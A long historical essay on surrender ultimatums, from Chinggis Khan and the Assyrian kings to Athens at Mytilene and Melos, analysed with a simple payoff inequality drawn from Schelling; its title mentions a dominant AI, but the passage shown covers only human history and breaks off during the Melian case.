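# Surrender-or-be-destroyed offers: how conquerors reward early capitulation, and whether a dominant AI could do the same

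## How a surrender-or-be-destroyed offer works

In a surrender-or-be-destroyed offer, a conqueror tells a town, an army or a people that they can submit now and live on tolerable terms, or resist and suffer something much worse. Conquerors have made such offers from the time of the Assyrian kings to the wars of the last hundred years. The offer usually takes the form of a summons, a formal demand for surrender before the attack.

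One of the plainest dates from early 1220, when Chinggis Khan's horsemen filled the plain around Zarnuq, a town near the Syr Darya river in Central Asia. According to the Persian historian Juvaini, in *The History of the World-Conqueror*, a Muslim envoy named Danishmand Hajib told the townspeople that if they fought, their citadel would be level ground within an hour, and that if they submitted they would keep their lives and property. They made him pledge to answer personally for any harm that came to them, and then they gave in. (Juvaini worked for the Mongols and wrote some thirty years later, so the eloquence is probably his own.)

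### The parts of the offer

That exchange contains most of the elements of a surrender-or-be-destroyed offer. The horsemen were a show of strength, meant to convince the town that its chances were poor. The envoy threatened those who resisted and offered terms, which are what a conqueror promises to those who surrender: always their lives, often their property, and sometimes their offices, their religion or a fixed rate of tax. His personal pledge was an assurance, a promise that people who comply will not be harmed anyway.

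Threats and terms can be very specific. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, quotes Herodotus's account of the instructions that Persian ambassadors carried to some Ionian Greek cities. If a city abandoned its allies, the Persians would leave its houses and temples unburnt and rule it no more harshly than before. If it fought and lost, they would sell the people as slaves, castrate the boys, carry the girls off to Bactria and confiscate the land. The ambassadors were to make the promise first, and the threats only if the city refused.

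The offer at Zarnuq had no deadline, and the army outside the gates made one unnecessary. The Russian general Alexander Suvorov set one in December 1790 at the Ottoman fortress of Izmail on the Danube. His note to the commander, reproduced in the Presidential Library's *Russian armies captured a Turkish fortress Izmail*, allowed 24 hours for reflection. It offered freedom for surrender within that time, no freedom after the first Russian shots, and death if the Russians stormed the walls. The commander refused, and Suvorov's troops stormed the fortress. Osipovsky's *The 1790 storming of Izmail by A. V. Suvorov* estimates that the Turkish side lost up to 15,000 dead, about half the traditional figure.

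A summons is a case of compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something. Deterrence, which uses a threat to stop someone from acting, is easier. "Cross this line and we shoot" needs no deadline, because the other side picks the moment, and each day without a crossing or a shot confirms the unspoken promise to leave people alone if they stay put. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, points out that compellence lacks both advantages. It needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever, but the deadline must leave enough time to comply. The promise to stop once the target complies is also hard to demonstrate beforehand. Schelling imagines someone who demands that you move back a mile and promises not to demand a second mile. Without a long record of keeping such promises, that person has little evidence to offer you.

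Surrendering is worse than retreating a mile, because a town that opens its gates gives up its means of refusing the next demand. After Zarnuq surrendered, the Mongols spared its people but levelled the citadel and took the young men for the attack on Bukhara.

### The defender's arithmetic

The defender's choice fits in one line of algebra. Let

- *f* be the value of staying free,
- *s* the value of life under the terms, if the conqueror keeps them,
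- *t* the value of falling into the conqueror's hands after resisting,
- *a* the chance that the conqueror keeps the terms,
- *h* the chance of holding out, whether behind the walls alone or with the help of relief (an outside force that comes to break the siege).

Broken terms count as 0. Surrender is then worth *a·s* on average, while resistance brings *f* with probability *h* and *t* the rest of the time. So surrender is better when

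*a·s* > *h·f* + (1 − *h*)·*t*

or, turned around, resistance pays only if *h* is above (*a·s* − *t*) / (*f* − *t*).

Suppose freedom is worth 100 and kept terms are worth 60. The units mean nothing in themselves, but they show which way things move.

| The conqueror's habits | *a* | *t* | Resistance pays if *h* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps terms, destroys resisters | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Keeps terms, treats late surrenderers mildly | 0.9 | 40 | 0.23 |
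| Often breaks terms, destroys resisters | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Often breaks terms, treats late surrenderers mildly | 0.3 | 40 | no minimum: it pays even at 0 |

A town facing a conqueror who keeps his word and shows resisters no mercy should surrender even if it has an even chance of holding out. If he keeps his word but is not harsh to resisters, a one-in-four chance is enough to justify fighting. If he is harsh but not trusted, a one-in-five chance is enough, because people who expect to die whether or not they surrender may as well fight. As Schelling puts it, the prospect of certain death may stun a man, "but it gives him no choice." The same cruelty therefore gains a conqueror far less when people don't trust his offer.

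The deadline also matters in the formula, because an offer hurries defenders only if it gets worse with time. If latecomers get the same deal that is on offer today, *t* equals *a·s*, which is 54 here, and the threshold drops to zero. Any hope of relief, however slim, is then a reason to wait, since the same terms will still be available later. The formula ignores hunger and bombardment, which make waiting harmful in practice.

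A conqueror with a reputation for leniency or treachery can make up for it by promising more, but he has to promise much more. If defenders have a one-in-five chance of holding out, a conqueror who is trusted and merciless can win them over with terms worth about 22. One who is trusted but lenient to latecomers has to offer 58, and one who is merciless but distrusted has to offer 67.

So a conqueror needs both harshness and good faith, which are hard to combine. Destroying one town lowers *t* for the next, but it may also lower *a* if the people there conclude that these soldiers do this to everyone. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* traces the credibility of assurances to power and to a reputation for restraint, and it is hard to build that reputation by destroying towns. The next town has to hear that people who submitted were spared, as well as that people who fought were killed.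 Once *t* is as low as it can go, further atrocities gain the conqueror nothing, and only better terms or more trust can move the threshold.

Without trust, both sides can miss a bargain they would prefer to fighting. Say the defenders have a 0.3 chance of holding out, so that fighting is worth 30 to them. Surrender is worth 60 if the conqueror keeps his terms, and he would much rather accept a surrender than lose men in an assault. But if the defenders put the chance of his good faith at 0.3, surrender is worth only 18 to them, and they fight. This is a commitment problem, meaning that the bargain fails because one side will later have reason to break it. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, observes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails. The conqueror's promise burdens him when the offer works, because he must then keep it, just after the defenders have handed over their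 weapons.

### What the conqueror gains

An army that can take a town by force may still offer terms, partly to spare its own soldiers. In the Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), the historian Gavin Daly notes how often British witnesses of sieges in Napoleonic Spain mentioned the horrific losses among the men who went through the breach. A quick surrender also saves time, since an army stuck outside one town cannot march on the next, and a relief force may be on its way to the defenders.

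The largest gain is often the town itself, with its people alive and working. Schelling remarks that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. Force can clear a field, but a conqueror who wants taxes needs farmers willing to plough it. Around 1230 a party at the court of Ögedei, Chinggis Khan's son and successor, proposed to destroy the population of northern China and turn the farmland into pasture. The adviser Yelü Chucai proposed instead to leave the people alive and tax them, which would bring in 500,000 liang of silver a year (nearly 19 tonnes), 80,000 pieces of silk and more than 400,000 shi of grain (almost 29,000 tonnes) (Sletneva 2022, *Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi*). Ögedei agreed to try it. From 1243 the salt monopoly of a single region brought in 900,000 liang a year.

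The pasture party's position shows when offers of this kind stop making sense. On Schelling's account, coercion can work when the coercer gains little from the victim's pain compared with what the victim can do for him. A conqueror who wants the land empty has no use for anyone's surrender, so he has no reason to keep terms with the people living there.

### Who decides and who pays

The analysis so far has treated "the defenders" as one person with one set of values. But a fortress holds at least a garrison (the soldiers defending it) and a population, both usually under a ruler who is somewhere else. The garrison, the population and the ruler can rightly respond differently to the same summons.

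With the earlier numbers, a difference in *t* alone can divide a town. Suppose the chance of holding out is 0.3 and everyone trusts the terms at 0.9. For inhabitants who face a sack (plunder and violence after capture), *t* is 0, so surrender is worth 54 and resistance 30. If the soldiers can expect quarter, meaning the enemy will spare them if they give up after a fight, their *t* might be 40. Surrender is still worth 54 to them, but resistance is worth 58. The townspeople therefore want to surrender, but the soldiers, who control the gates, want to fight.

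Something close to this happened in Spain in 1812 and 1813. The French garrisons of Badajoz and San Sebastián, following a general order Napoleon issued in 1810, refused to surrender after British guns had breached the walls. The British stormed both towns, gave quarter to the French, and then spent about three days sacking the homes of Spaniards they had come to liberate. These residents suffered most, though they had no say in the decision to hold out. Daly puts the number of civilians killed in Badajoz at around 125, fewer than legend has it.

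At Bukhara in 1220, the soldiers had more to fear than the townspeople. The citizens opened their gates, but the Sultan's troops fought on from the citadel because, Juvaini writes, they feared for their lives. The Mongols burned most of the town to reach the soldiers, drove the citizens against the citadel walls, and afterwards killed the garrison. The citizens lost their houses despite surrendering in time, because the soldiers had held out.

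Rulers are even further removed from the harm. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), concedes in a footnote that a war can be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population suffers the losses. Schelling makes a related point about the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs hurt Londoners, who might have fled or panicked, but they affected Churchill's government mostly by slowing transport and production, and a few casualties were not going to change its decisions.

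Attackers deliberately exploit suffering and divisions among the besieged. When the American general Winfield Scott was shelling Veracruz in 1847, the foreign consuls asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused, counting on the misery inside to help bring about the surrender. A subtler attacker makes each group a separate offer and lets the groups quarrel over the offers.

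### What the arithmetic leaves out

Some people would rather die than surrender, and some believe that God forbids surrender or will send help. One could fit these motives into the formula by giving *f* an enormous value or *s* a negative one, but with enough freedom to choose the values, any decision comes out rational. It seems better to apply the inequality only to people who are weighing outcomes, and to accept that some defenders aren't.

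Honour can also benefit defenders in later conflicts. The inequality leaves out this benefit because it covers only one town in one siege. Schelling cites the fifteenth-century Swiss, who would not retreat before superior numbers and neither gave quarter nor accepted it. They lost some battles that way, but gained a reputation that made other powers hesitate to attack them.

Attackers act out of anger as much as defenders do. European custom allowed troops to sack a town they had taken by storm, and Daly lists three traditional justifications: vengeance for the men lost in the assault, a warning to other towns, and a reward to soldiers for risking their lives. Only the warning has anything to do with bargaining. Schelling, drawing on the military historian Lynn Montross, describes the slaughter at Jerusalem in 1099 as the release of emotions the besiegers had held in while they took more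 punishment than they could give. In his account, discipline could not contain those emotions once the walls were breached.

If that is right, the commander only partly controls *a* and *t*. Shakespeare's Henry V uses this as a threat at Harfleur, when he urges the town to yield while his soldiers are still under his command. But the speech also weakens his assurance, because a king who says he cannot restrain his men after storming the town gives it some reason to wonder whether he can restrain them after a surrender.

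## Assyria, Jerusalem and the biblical law of siege

Henry V presents the sack of Harfleur as something his soldiers might do in spite of him, whereas Assyrian kings took personal credit for their armies' violence. Assyria began as a kingdom in what is now northern Iraq, and by the seventh century BC it dominated the Middle East from the Mediterranean to the Persian Gulf. Its kings had scribes record in the first person whom they had flayed, burned and carried off.

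Oracc's *Ashurnasirpal II 001*, an online edition of King Ashurnasirpal's annals, records both submission and resistance in 882 BC. The governor of Sūḫu, which had never sent its governor to Assyria before, brought silver and gold to Nineveh to save his life. The city of Sūru had murdered its pro-Assyrian governor and installed an outsider as king. As the army approached, the nobles and elders came out, grasped Ashurnasirpal's feet and told him to kill or spare them as he pleased. He flayed the magnates who had rebelled, draped their skins over a pile outside the gate, and raised the region's tribute. The people of Tēla trusted in their three walls and stayed inside. Ashurnasirpal killed 3,000 of their fighting men, cut the hands, noses and ears off captives, burned adolescent boys and girls, and destroyed the city.

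### Who was meant to be frightened?

Few foreigners can have read any of this. *Approaching the early Neo-Assyrian period* (2025) says that builders usually buried the kings' inscribed tablets and prisms in the foundations of palaces, and that the texts were not mainly for human readers. Collins, in *Gods, Heroes, Rituals, and Violence*, notes that the palace reliefs, stone panels carved with sieges and executions, lined interior walls in rooms so dark that visitors probably needed lamps to make out the small figures. The carvings in the courtyard leading to the throne room, which more people saw, showed foreigners bringing tribute.

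News of the punishments spread more effectively through soldiers and surviving victims. Soldiers went home after each year's campaign and told their neighbours about it. In 744 BC, Tiglath-pileser III cut the hands off captured warriors in western Iran and released them in their own country.

Historians have often called all this calculated terror, meaning cruelty that the kings staged so that the next city would give in. The best evidence for that view is that the Assyrians sometimes impaled people in the middle of a siege, as Radner (2015) found by collecting the known cases in *High visibility punishment and deterrent*. At Amedi and Uda in 866 BC, Ashurnasirpal put live captives on stakes around the walls, and both cities submitted. At Damascus in 733 BC, Tiglath-pileser impaled the king's leading men while their countrymen watched, and cut down the orchards. Preparing stakes and felling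 trees took time, which gave the people inside many chances to surrender. But the method could fail. At Sarrabanu in 731 BC, the Assyrians impaled the city's leader outside his own gate and still needed a siege ramp and battering rams to get in.

Radner doesn't think the cruelty was indiscriminate. She thinks the one supposed mass impalement, of 700 men at Pitura, is a copying error, because another inscription gives the number as five. The Assyrians also used impalement on the king's own subjects for theft and defiance of the state. Fuchs (2009), in *Waren die Assyrer grausam?* ("Were the Assyrians cruel?"), adds that the passages on Sūru and Tēla are the only two of such length and detail in the royal inscriptions. Dewar (2021), in *The Burning of Captives in the Assyrian Royal Inscriptions*, similarly calls the burning of captives rare and says it is the only violence against children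 that the kings describe.

Fuchs also mentions some Elamite prisoners whose lips Sennacherib had cut off. Sennacherib's inscriptions leave this out, and we know of it only because his grandson captured the same men 46 years later. The omission would be odd if the inscriptions were meant as threats. The historian Eckart Frahm, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his history of Assyria, thinks the boasts were meant to impress the gods and future kings. The two views fit together well enough, since the stakes set up outside a city wall were meant for the people inside and the inscriptions had a different audience.

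The terror may not have lasted. After Ashurnasirpal destroyed Tēla, the stronghold of a land called Nirbu, the surviving Nirbeans came down and submitted. He gave them back their houses, increased their tribute and took their sons as hostages. Nirbu rebelled again before the year was out, perhaps because the rebels had seen that people who surrendered late could still go home.

### The price list of 701 BC

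Sennacherib's campaign of 701 BC shows how the system worked across a whole region. Several rulers in the Levant had thrown off Assyrian control, including Hezekiah, king of Judah, whose capital was Jerusalem. Oracc's *Sennacherib 004*, which dates from 700 BC, records a different outcome for nearly every degree of compliance.

| Who | What they did | What Sennacherib did |
|---|---|---|
| Eight kings, including those of Ashdod, Moab and Edom | Brought four times the usual gifts and kissed his feet | Accepted the gifts, and later gave Ashdod some of Judah's towns |
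| Sidon | The king fled overseas and his cities submitted | Appointed a new king and fixed a yearly tribute |
| Ashkelon | The king refused to submit | Deported him and his family, and plundered four of his towns |
| Ekron | Nobles and citizens handed their pro-Assyrian king to Hezekiah and got help from Egypt | Killed the guilty nobles, took guilty citizens captive, freed the rest and restored the king |
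| Judah | Hezekiah held out | Took 46 walled towns and 200,150 people, and raised the tribute |

Sennacherib explains that the four towns near Ashkelon "had not submitted to me quickly", so the terms had a deadline, even if nobody had announced it. By his own account, he also treated the people of Ekron more selectively than Assyria's reputation would suggest. A citizen who had stayed out of the revolt had some reason to expect mercy, and so had less reason to fight beside the rebels.

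Deportation was a punishment, but it also supplied Assyria with people. Sennacherib settled conquered populations in captured fortresses and drafted 10,000 archers and 10,000 shield bearers from the captives of this campaign. Many historians think the figure of 200,150 captives is too high for a kingdom as small as Judah. The reliefs from his palace at Nineveh show the deportation from Lachish, a Judean town that his annals never name. Families carry their belongings out of the town while soldiers flay two men and raise three corpses on poles. Radner agrees with the archaeologist David Ussishkin that the soldiers raised the poles after the town had fallen, near the road that the deportees would take. If so, the corpses were a warning to the survivors and came too late to hasten the surrender of Lachish itself.

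### The speech at the wall

COJS's *Hezekiah's Defeat* sets Sennacherib's account beside the Judean one in 2 Kings 18 and 19. In both, the Assyrians took Judah's fortified towns. In Kings, Hezekiah then sent word to Sennacherib at Lachish, admitting he had done wrong and offering to pay whatever was asked. Sennacherib demanded 300 talents of silver and 30 of gold (a talent was roughly 30 kilograms), and Hezekiah stripped the gold from the temple doors to pay him. Sennacherib's account gives the same figure for the gold but 800 talents for the silver.

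An Assyrian army came to Jerusalem anyway. Its spokesman, whom the Bible calls by his title, the Rabshakeh, met three of Hezekiah's ministers outside the wall and began by arguing that no one would rescue them. He said Egypt was a broken reed that would pierce the hand of anyone who leaned on it. He said God would not help either, because Hezekiah had torn down God's altars and God himself had sent the Assyrians. He even offered Judah 2,000 horses if it could find riders for them.

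The ministers asked him to speak Aramaic, the language of diplomacy, so that the men on the wall would not understand. He answered that his message was for those men, who would soon be eating their own dung and drinking their own urine along with their masters. Then he shouted to them in their own language that Hezekiah could not save them and that no other nation's god had rescued it from Assyria. He promised that if they came out and made peace, they would live. Each of them would eat from his own vine and fig tree and drink from his own cistern, until Sennacherib came to take them to another land with grain, wine, olives and honey.

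The Rabshakeh's offer is very well made. In the terms of the inequality set out earlier, he lowers *h*, the chance of holding out, by dismissing first Egypt and then God as sources of help. He lowers *t*, the value of resisting and losing, by describing the famine to come. He raises *s*, the value of surrendering, by offering food and water that the besieged could have that day. He addresses the people who would suffer most in a siege and promises Hezekiah nothing. The king of Ashkelon had gone into exile with his whole family, so Hezekiah had much less to gain from surrender than ordinary people who wanted to return to their fig trees.

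The promise of deportation may have been the most believable part of the speech. Some twenty years earlier, Assyria had deported many people from Samaria, the capital of the neighbouring kingdom of Israel, so a promise to let the people of Jerusalem stay home for good would have sounded false. Still, the prospect of deportation made the terms rather poor. The Assyrians would deport people who surrendered as well as those who resisted, though later and in more comfort.

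The weakest part of the Assyrian offer was the assurance. If the Bible has the order right, Hezekiah had just paid for a withdrawal and got a demand for his city instead, which is the second mile that Schelling's retreating man worries about. In Sennacherib's account, Hezekiah sent the payment to Nineveh after the Assyrian king had left, so it looks like the settlement that ended the war. Many biblical scholars think the chapters in Kings join separate accounts, in which case an editor may have put the events in that order. In Sennacherib's version nobody cheated Hezekiah, but the men on the wall still had only the word of a king who was deporting people from their country.

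Hezekiah had ordered them not to answer, so they said nothing. The order was sensible because an offer made to each man separately is most dangerous once people start discussing it and wondering who will leave first.

The speech was recorded by Judean writers who knew the outcome, and an Assyrian officer probably didn't argue in quite such biblical terms. But the tactic is credible. A letter found at Nimrud, in northern Iraq, describes how officials of Tiglath-pileser III stood before a gate of Babylon about thirty years earlier and urged the citizens to abandon the rebel who held the city.

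### Why Jerusalem did not fall

Sennacherib says that he shut Hezekiah up "like a bird in a cage", an image Tiglath-pileser had used for the king of Damascus. Sennacherib lists 46 captured towns but does not say that he took Jerusalem, which he would surely have mentioned. Historians and believers have explained the city's survival in several ways.

- In 2 Kings, the angel of the Lord kills 185,000 men in the Assyrian camp in one night, and Sennacherib goes home. Readers who want a natural cause often suggest an epidemic. Herodotus tells an Egyptian story in which mice gnaw through the Assyrians' bowstrings, and some have seen a memory of disease in that as well.
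- The Bible also reports that an army under Taharqa, of the Kushite dynasty then ruling Egypt, was on its way. Sennacherib claims to have beaten the Egyptians and their allies at Eltekeh. Those who credit the rescue to Egypt have to suppose either that he exaggerated or that a second force appeared.
- Hezekiah had prepared. The Biblical Archaeology Society suggests that he saved the city by protecting its water supply.
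- The two kings made a bargain. Hezekiah paid, lost territory and remained on the throne as a vassal.

The bargain accounts for most of the evidence. Sennacherib says that he brought Ekron's king out of Jerusalem, and since he never took the city, Hezekiah must have handed the man over. Sennacherib also describes using ramps, battering rams and sapping against the other towns, but only a blockade at Jerusalem. In 2 Kings, the prophet Isaiah promises that no Assyrian will build a siege ramp there. So the Assyrians may never have assaulted the city. The bargain does not explain why Hezekiah kept his throne when the king of Ashkelon lost his. Strong walls, a good water supply, disease or an Egyptian army could each have made it too hard to remove him.

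### The law in Deuteronomy

The Bible also contains instructions for an Israelite army on the other side of the wall. They come in Deuteronomy 20, presented as a speech by Moses before the Israelites enter Canaan. In the translation in Biblia's *Deuteronomy 20:10–20* and the verses that follow, the rules run like this:

- **Verse 10.** An army that approaches a city must first offer it terms of peace. A note in Sefaria gives "call on it to surrender" as another possible translation.
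- **Verse 11.** If the city accepts and opens its gates, everyone in it owes forced labour.
- **Verses 12–14.** If it refuses, the army besieges it. When the city falls, the soldiers kill all the men and take the women, children, livestock and goods as plunder.
- **Verses 15–18.** All this applies only to distant cities. In the cities of the peoples living in the promised land, the Israelites must leave nothing alive that breathes, so that these peoples cannot teach them to worship other gods.
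- **Verses 19–20.** During a long siege the army may eat from the fruit trees but not cut them down. It may use other trees for siege works.

For a distant city this summons is complete but harsh, since its terms protect life but not freedom. The law makes no provision for a city that changes its mind during the siege, so its men would have to decide before the fighting began. A woman's position was different, because she faced servitude if the city surrendered and capture if it fell. A law in the following chapter lets a soldier marry a captive woman but gives her some protection, and Markl describes it as the only surviving ancient law on the subject.

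The nearby peoples get no offer. The Israelites are to have the land without them, much as one faction at Ögedei's court wanted northern China emptied for pasture, so these peoples have nothing to lose by fighting.

The story of the Gibeonites in Joshua 9 illustrates this clearly. After the Israelites destroy Jericho and Ai, most of the local kings join forces to fight. The people of Gibeon, who live a few days' march away, instead send envoys with worn-out sacks, patched sandals and mouldy bread, who claim to be from a very distant country. The Israelite leaders swear to let them live, and learn three days later that they are neighbours. The leaders keep the oath but make the Gibeonites woodcutters and water carriers. The Gibeonites explain that they lied because they had heard about the command to kill everyone and feared for their lives.

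So the Gibeonites got very nearly the terms that verse 11 gives a distant city, but only by lying. Their story has more to do with fear and deception than with repentance, although Bible Hub's *Deuteronomy 20*, a devotional commentary, takes them as proof that repentance opens the way to mercy. It also shows how much Israel stood to gain from an offer it was forbidden to make, because one town left the enemy alliance without a fight. Five kings promptly attacked Gibeon for defecting, and Joshua marched to its defence. The assurance held for generations, until King Saul, according to 2 Samuel 21, tried to wipe the Gibeonites out.

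Scholars disagree about when this passage was written. Many date the core of Deuteronomy to the seventh century BC, when Judah had long experience of Assyrian power. In *Averting Curses in the Law of War*, Quick (2020) lists scholars who relate the rules for captured cities to Assyrian practice. She also cites others who think editors combined conflicting traditions about war, which would explain why the passage orders an offer of peace and then excludes the nearest peoples from it.

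The ban on felling fruit trees has caused the most argument. Assyrian armies cut down orchards in front of besieged cities to press them into surrender, and since the nineteenth century many commentators have read the ban as a response to this practice. Hasel, in *Military practice and polemic*, treats the siege law as a polemic against the practices of Israel's neighbours, but looks to the second millennium BC as well as the first. Other scholars link the ban to the Babylonian invasions of the early sixth century BC. Quick herself points out that armies destroyed crops in many periods, the Greeks included, so the ban can't settle the law's date. Nor can the law's use of forced labour, which Ashurnasirpal imposed on people who grasped his feet, because a conqueror could easily have thought of putting the defeated to work without an Assyrian example.

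## Athens, Mytilene and Melos, 428–416 BC

Deuteronomy's law does not cover a city that surrenders partway through a siege. Mytilene surrendered to Athens this way in 427 BC, and the Athenian citizens' assembly met twice in two days to decide whether to kill its men.

Athens was fighting Sparta and its allies in the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), and drew much of its money from an empire of islands and coastal cities around the Aegean Sea. Mytilene, the main city on the island of Lesbos, still had its own fleet and government when it revolted in 428. Athenian generals ordered the city to hand over its ships and pull down its walls, and it refused. Thucydides, a former Athenian general, gives the rebels' reasons in his history, *The Peloponnesian War*, through a speech by their envoys to the Spartans. The envoys said Athens had led its strong allies against the weak ones first, so that the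 strong would have no one to help them when their turn came. Sparta sent forty ships to help Mytilene, but they arrived too late, and the city surrendered unconditionally.

### Cleon and Diodotus

The assembly, still furious, voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. By the next day many citizens regretted it, so the assembly met again. Thucydides reports two of the speeches in *The Mitylenian Debate*.

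Cleon, the most powerful popular politician of the day, wanted the sentence to stand. He said that the allies obeyed Athens because it was strong, and that kindness would gain it nothing. He argued that every ally would revolt on the slightest pretext if it could win its freedom by revolting and risked nothing very terrible by failing.

Diodotus replied that the assembly's job was to decide what served Athens, however guilty the Mytileneans were. He argued that harsh penalties deter poorly, because no city ever revolted without believing that it would win. The inequality from the first section partly supports him, since *t*, the value of fighting and losing, matters only to the extent that rebels expect to lose. Suppose an ally values loyalty at 60, freedom at 100, a mild punishment at 40 and death at 0. Rebels who put their chances of winning at 0.9 will value revolt at 94 if defeat brings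 the mild punishment and 90 if it brings death, so they will revolt either way. But a more cautious city, which puts its chances at 0.4, will value revolt at 64 in the mild case and 40 in the harsh one, so Cleon's threat would keep it loyal.

Diodotus's argument was stronger on what happens once a revolt has begun. As things stood, he said, a rebel city that saw it could not win would come to terms while it could still repay Athens's costs and go on paying tribute. If Athens killed everyone regardless, every rebel city would prepare better and hold out to the last, since it would be "all one whether it surrender late or soon". Athens would then pay for a long siege and capture a ruined city that yielded no revenue.

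This is an early argument for graded terms, in which the penalty gets worse with each stage of resistance, so defenders always have something left to lose. But giving rebels a way out also makes revolt safer to try, as Cleon argued. Diodotus proposed to deal with that by watching the allies closely before they revolted.

Diodotus also wanted Athens to treat the common people differently from the oligarchs, as Sennacherib had done in a similar way at Ekron. The commons of Mytilene had surrendered the town as soon as they got hold of weapons, he said, and if Athens killed them anyway, the commons of the next city would stand by their rulers. He thought it best to overlook any guilt the commons had.

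Diodotus's motion to spare most of the Mytilenaeans won by a few votes. A second ship set out about a day and a night behind the first, with a crew who ate as they rowed and slept in turns. It arrived just after the Athenian commander had read the original order, but before he had carried it out. The Athenians still executed more than a thousand men as ringleaders, on Cleon's motion. They also pulled down the walls, took the fleet and divided most of the island's farmland into 3,000 lots. Athenians received 2,700 of these by lot and rented them back to the Lesbians for two minae a year each, or 90 talents a year in total. They could not have collected this rent if they had killed the people who paid it.

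Two revolts in northern Greece in 423, which Bosworth (2009) compares in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, offer a rough test of Diodotus's prediction. Mende fell almost at once because its people were divided, and the Athenian generals prevented a general massacre and let the citizens keep their property and constitution. The assembly had already condemned the people of Scione to death and slavery on Cleon's proposal, and they held out until 421, when Sparta abandoned them in a peace treaty. The Athenians then carried out the sentence. This fits Diodotus's prediction, although Bosworth thinks Mende's treatment must have given Scione some hope of mercy too.

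### Plataea's trial

In the same summer as the debate over Mytilene, the Spartans accepted the surrender of Plataea, a small town near Thebes and an ally of Athens. The Spartans had earlier offered the town much better terms. According to Thucydides, the Spartan king Archidamus first asked only that Plataea stay neutral. The Plataeans feared that once he had gone, the Athenians or the Thebans would seize the town, so he offered to hold it in trust. The Plataeans would give him a list of their boundaries and fruit trees, live elsewhere on an allowance, and get everything back after the war.

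The offer was an unusually careful attempt to reassure the Plataeans. But their wives and children were in Athens, and Thucydides says the Athenians promised to help, so the town refused.

By 427 the defenders of Plataea were starving and no relief had come. The Spartan commander could have stormed the town but had orders not to. A future peace might oblige each side to give back the places it had captured, and Sparta wanted to be able to say that Plataea had come over voluntarily, so that it could keep the town. His herald promised that Spartan judges would punish the guilty, "but no one without form of law" (translation from Perseus, an online library of classical texts). The Plataeans surrendered at once.

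Five judges arrived, brought no charges, and asked the prisoners whether they had done Sparta or its allies any service in the present war. The Plataeans spoke instead of what they had done for Greece against the Persians. They asked Sparta, if it was not persuaded, to put them back where they had been before the surrender and let them take their chances. The judges then called the prisoners up one by one, repeated the question, and ordered the death of every man who answered no. The Spartans killed at least 200 Plataeans and 25 Athenians and enslaved the women.

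Mytilene had surrendered without conditions, and most of its people lived. The Plataeans had a promise, which Sparta arguably kept, since it did hold a trial of sorts. But the promise left Sparta free to decide what counted as guilt. Thucydides thinks it acted mainly to please the Thebans, whose help it needed in the war. So defenders estimating *a*, the chance that a conqueror keeps his terms, also have to consider what his allies want.

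### The Melian Dialogue

Melos was a small Aegean island of perhaps 3,000 people, a Spartan colony that had stayed outside the Athenian empire. In the summer of 416, while formally at peace with Sparta, Athens landed an army there from 38 ships. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Smith's translation, 1919), the army had 1,200 Athenian heavy infantry, about 1,500 more from the allies, and 320 archers. Before doing any damage, the generals sent envoys to demand surrender.

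The oligarchs who governed Melos heard the Athenian envoys in private, which kept them from appealing directly to the people, as the Rabshakeh had done when he shouted past Hezekiah's ministers to the men on the wall. Historians call Thucydides' account of the exchange the Melian Dialogue.

The Athenian envoys began by ruling out arguments from justice. They would not claim any right to their empire, and they did not want to hear that Melos had done them no wrong. They said that right was a question only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ...". Bosworth reads the Greek more narrowly, as saying that states settle disputes by justice when both are under equal compulsion to settle. Athens and Sparta had both needed peace in 421, so they could haggle over what was fair, but Melos could not put pressure on Athens.

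The Melians tried to bring fairness back in by appealing to Athens' self-interest. Athens might fall one day, they said, and would then want others to listen to appeals to fairness. The Athenian envoys answered that a defeated Athens would have less to fear from a rival power like Sparta than from its own rebellious subjects, and that Athens would take the risk.

The Melians asked how serving Athens could be as good for them as ruling was for the Athenians. The envoys replied that if Melos submitted, it would escape the worst and Athens would gain by not destroying it.

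Then the Melians proposed neutrality. The envoys refused. They said Melian friendship would harm Athens more than Melian hostility, because Athens's subjects believed that independent states kept their freedom by being strong, and would conclude that Athens had left Melos alone out of fear. The Melians objected that an attack on one neutral would make enemies of all the others. The envoys were less worried about free cities on the mainland than about islanders and about subjects who already resented Athens. If Athens wanted to impress those subjects, no concession short of submission could have satisfied it.

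Much of the rest of the discussion was about whether Melos could hold out. The Melians said it would be cowardly to submit without trying everything, and the envoys told them that honour was at stake only in an equal contest. The Melians said that war was unpredictable, and the envoys replied that hope was for people with resources to spare. The Melians also said they trusted the gods to help just men against unjust ones, and the envoys answered that gods and men alike rule wherever they can.

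The Melians' remaining hope was Sparta, which they expected to help them out of kinship and shame, and to keep the trust of its friends. The Athenian envoys said that the Spartans were more prone than any other people to confuse what suited them with what was right, and were unlikely to cross a sea that Athens controlled. The Melians thought some ships might slip through, or that Sparta might invade Athenian territory instead.

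The envoys ended with their terms, which would let Melos keep its land as a tribute-paying ally. They did not say how much tribute Melos would pay, but Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC* lists it at 15 talents a year, as much as the far larger islands of Naxos and Andros. The Melians refused to give up in a moment the freedom of a 700-year-old city, and again offered to stay neutral.

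### Should the Melians have accepted?

The Melians called the terms slavery, but they never said that Athens would break its word. The dispute was about *s*, the value of life under the terms, and *h*, the chance of holding out. Under the first section's figures for a trusted and merciless conqueror, Melos needed a better than even chance of holding out to justify fighting. Even if its rulers valued life as a tributary at only 20, they needed a chance of about one in five. That looks optimistic, because Sparta had reached Mytilene too late and abandoned Scione, and Athens had not saved Plataea.

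The Melians had some reason to doubt the threat. Bosworth's short encyclopedia entry, *Athens and Melos*, says that the Athenians made a perfunctory raid in 426 and soon left, and that their demand for tribute in 425 did not bring Melos into the empire. Bosworth also says that Greeks generally spared people who surrendered unconditionally, so the Melians may have expected much the same terms for surrendering after a few months' siege as for surrendering at once. The envoys spoke of destruction but did not say explicitly that they would kill men who surrendered late.

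The oligarchs also had their own power to protect. The envoys suggested that the common people might have liked the offer, and the way the siege ended gives this some support.

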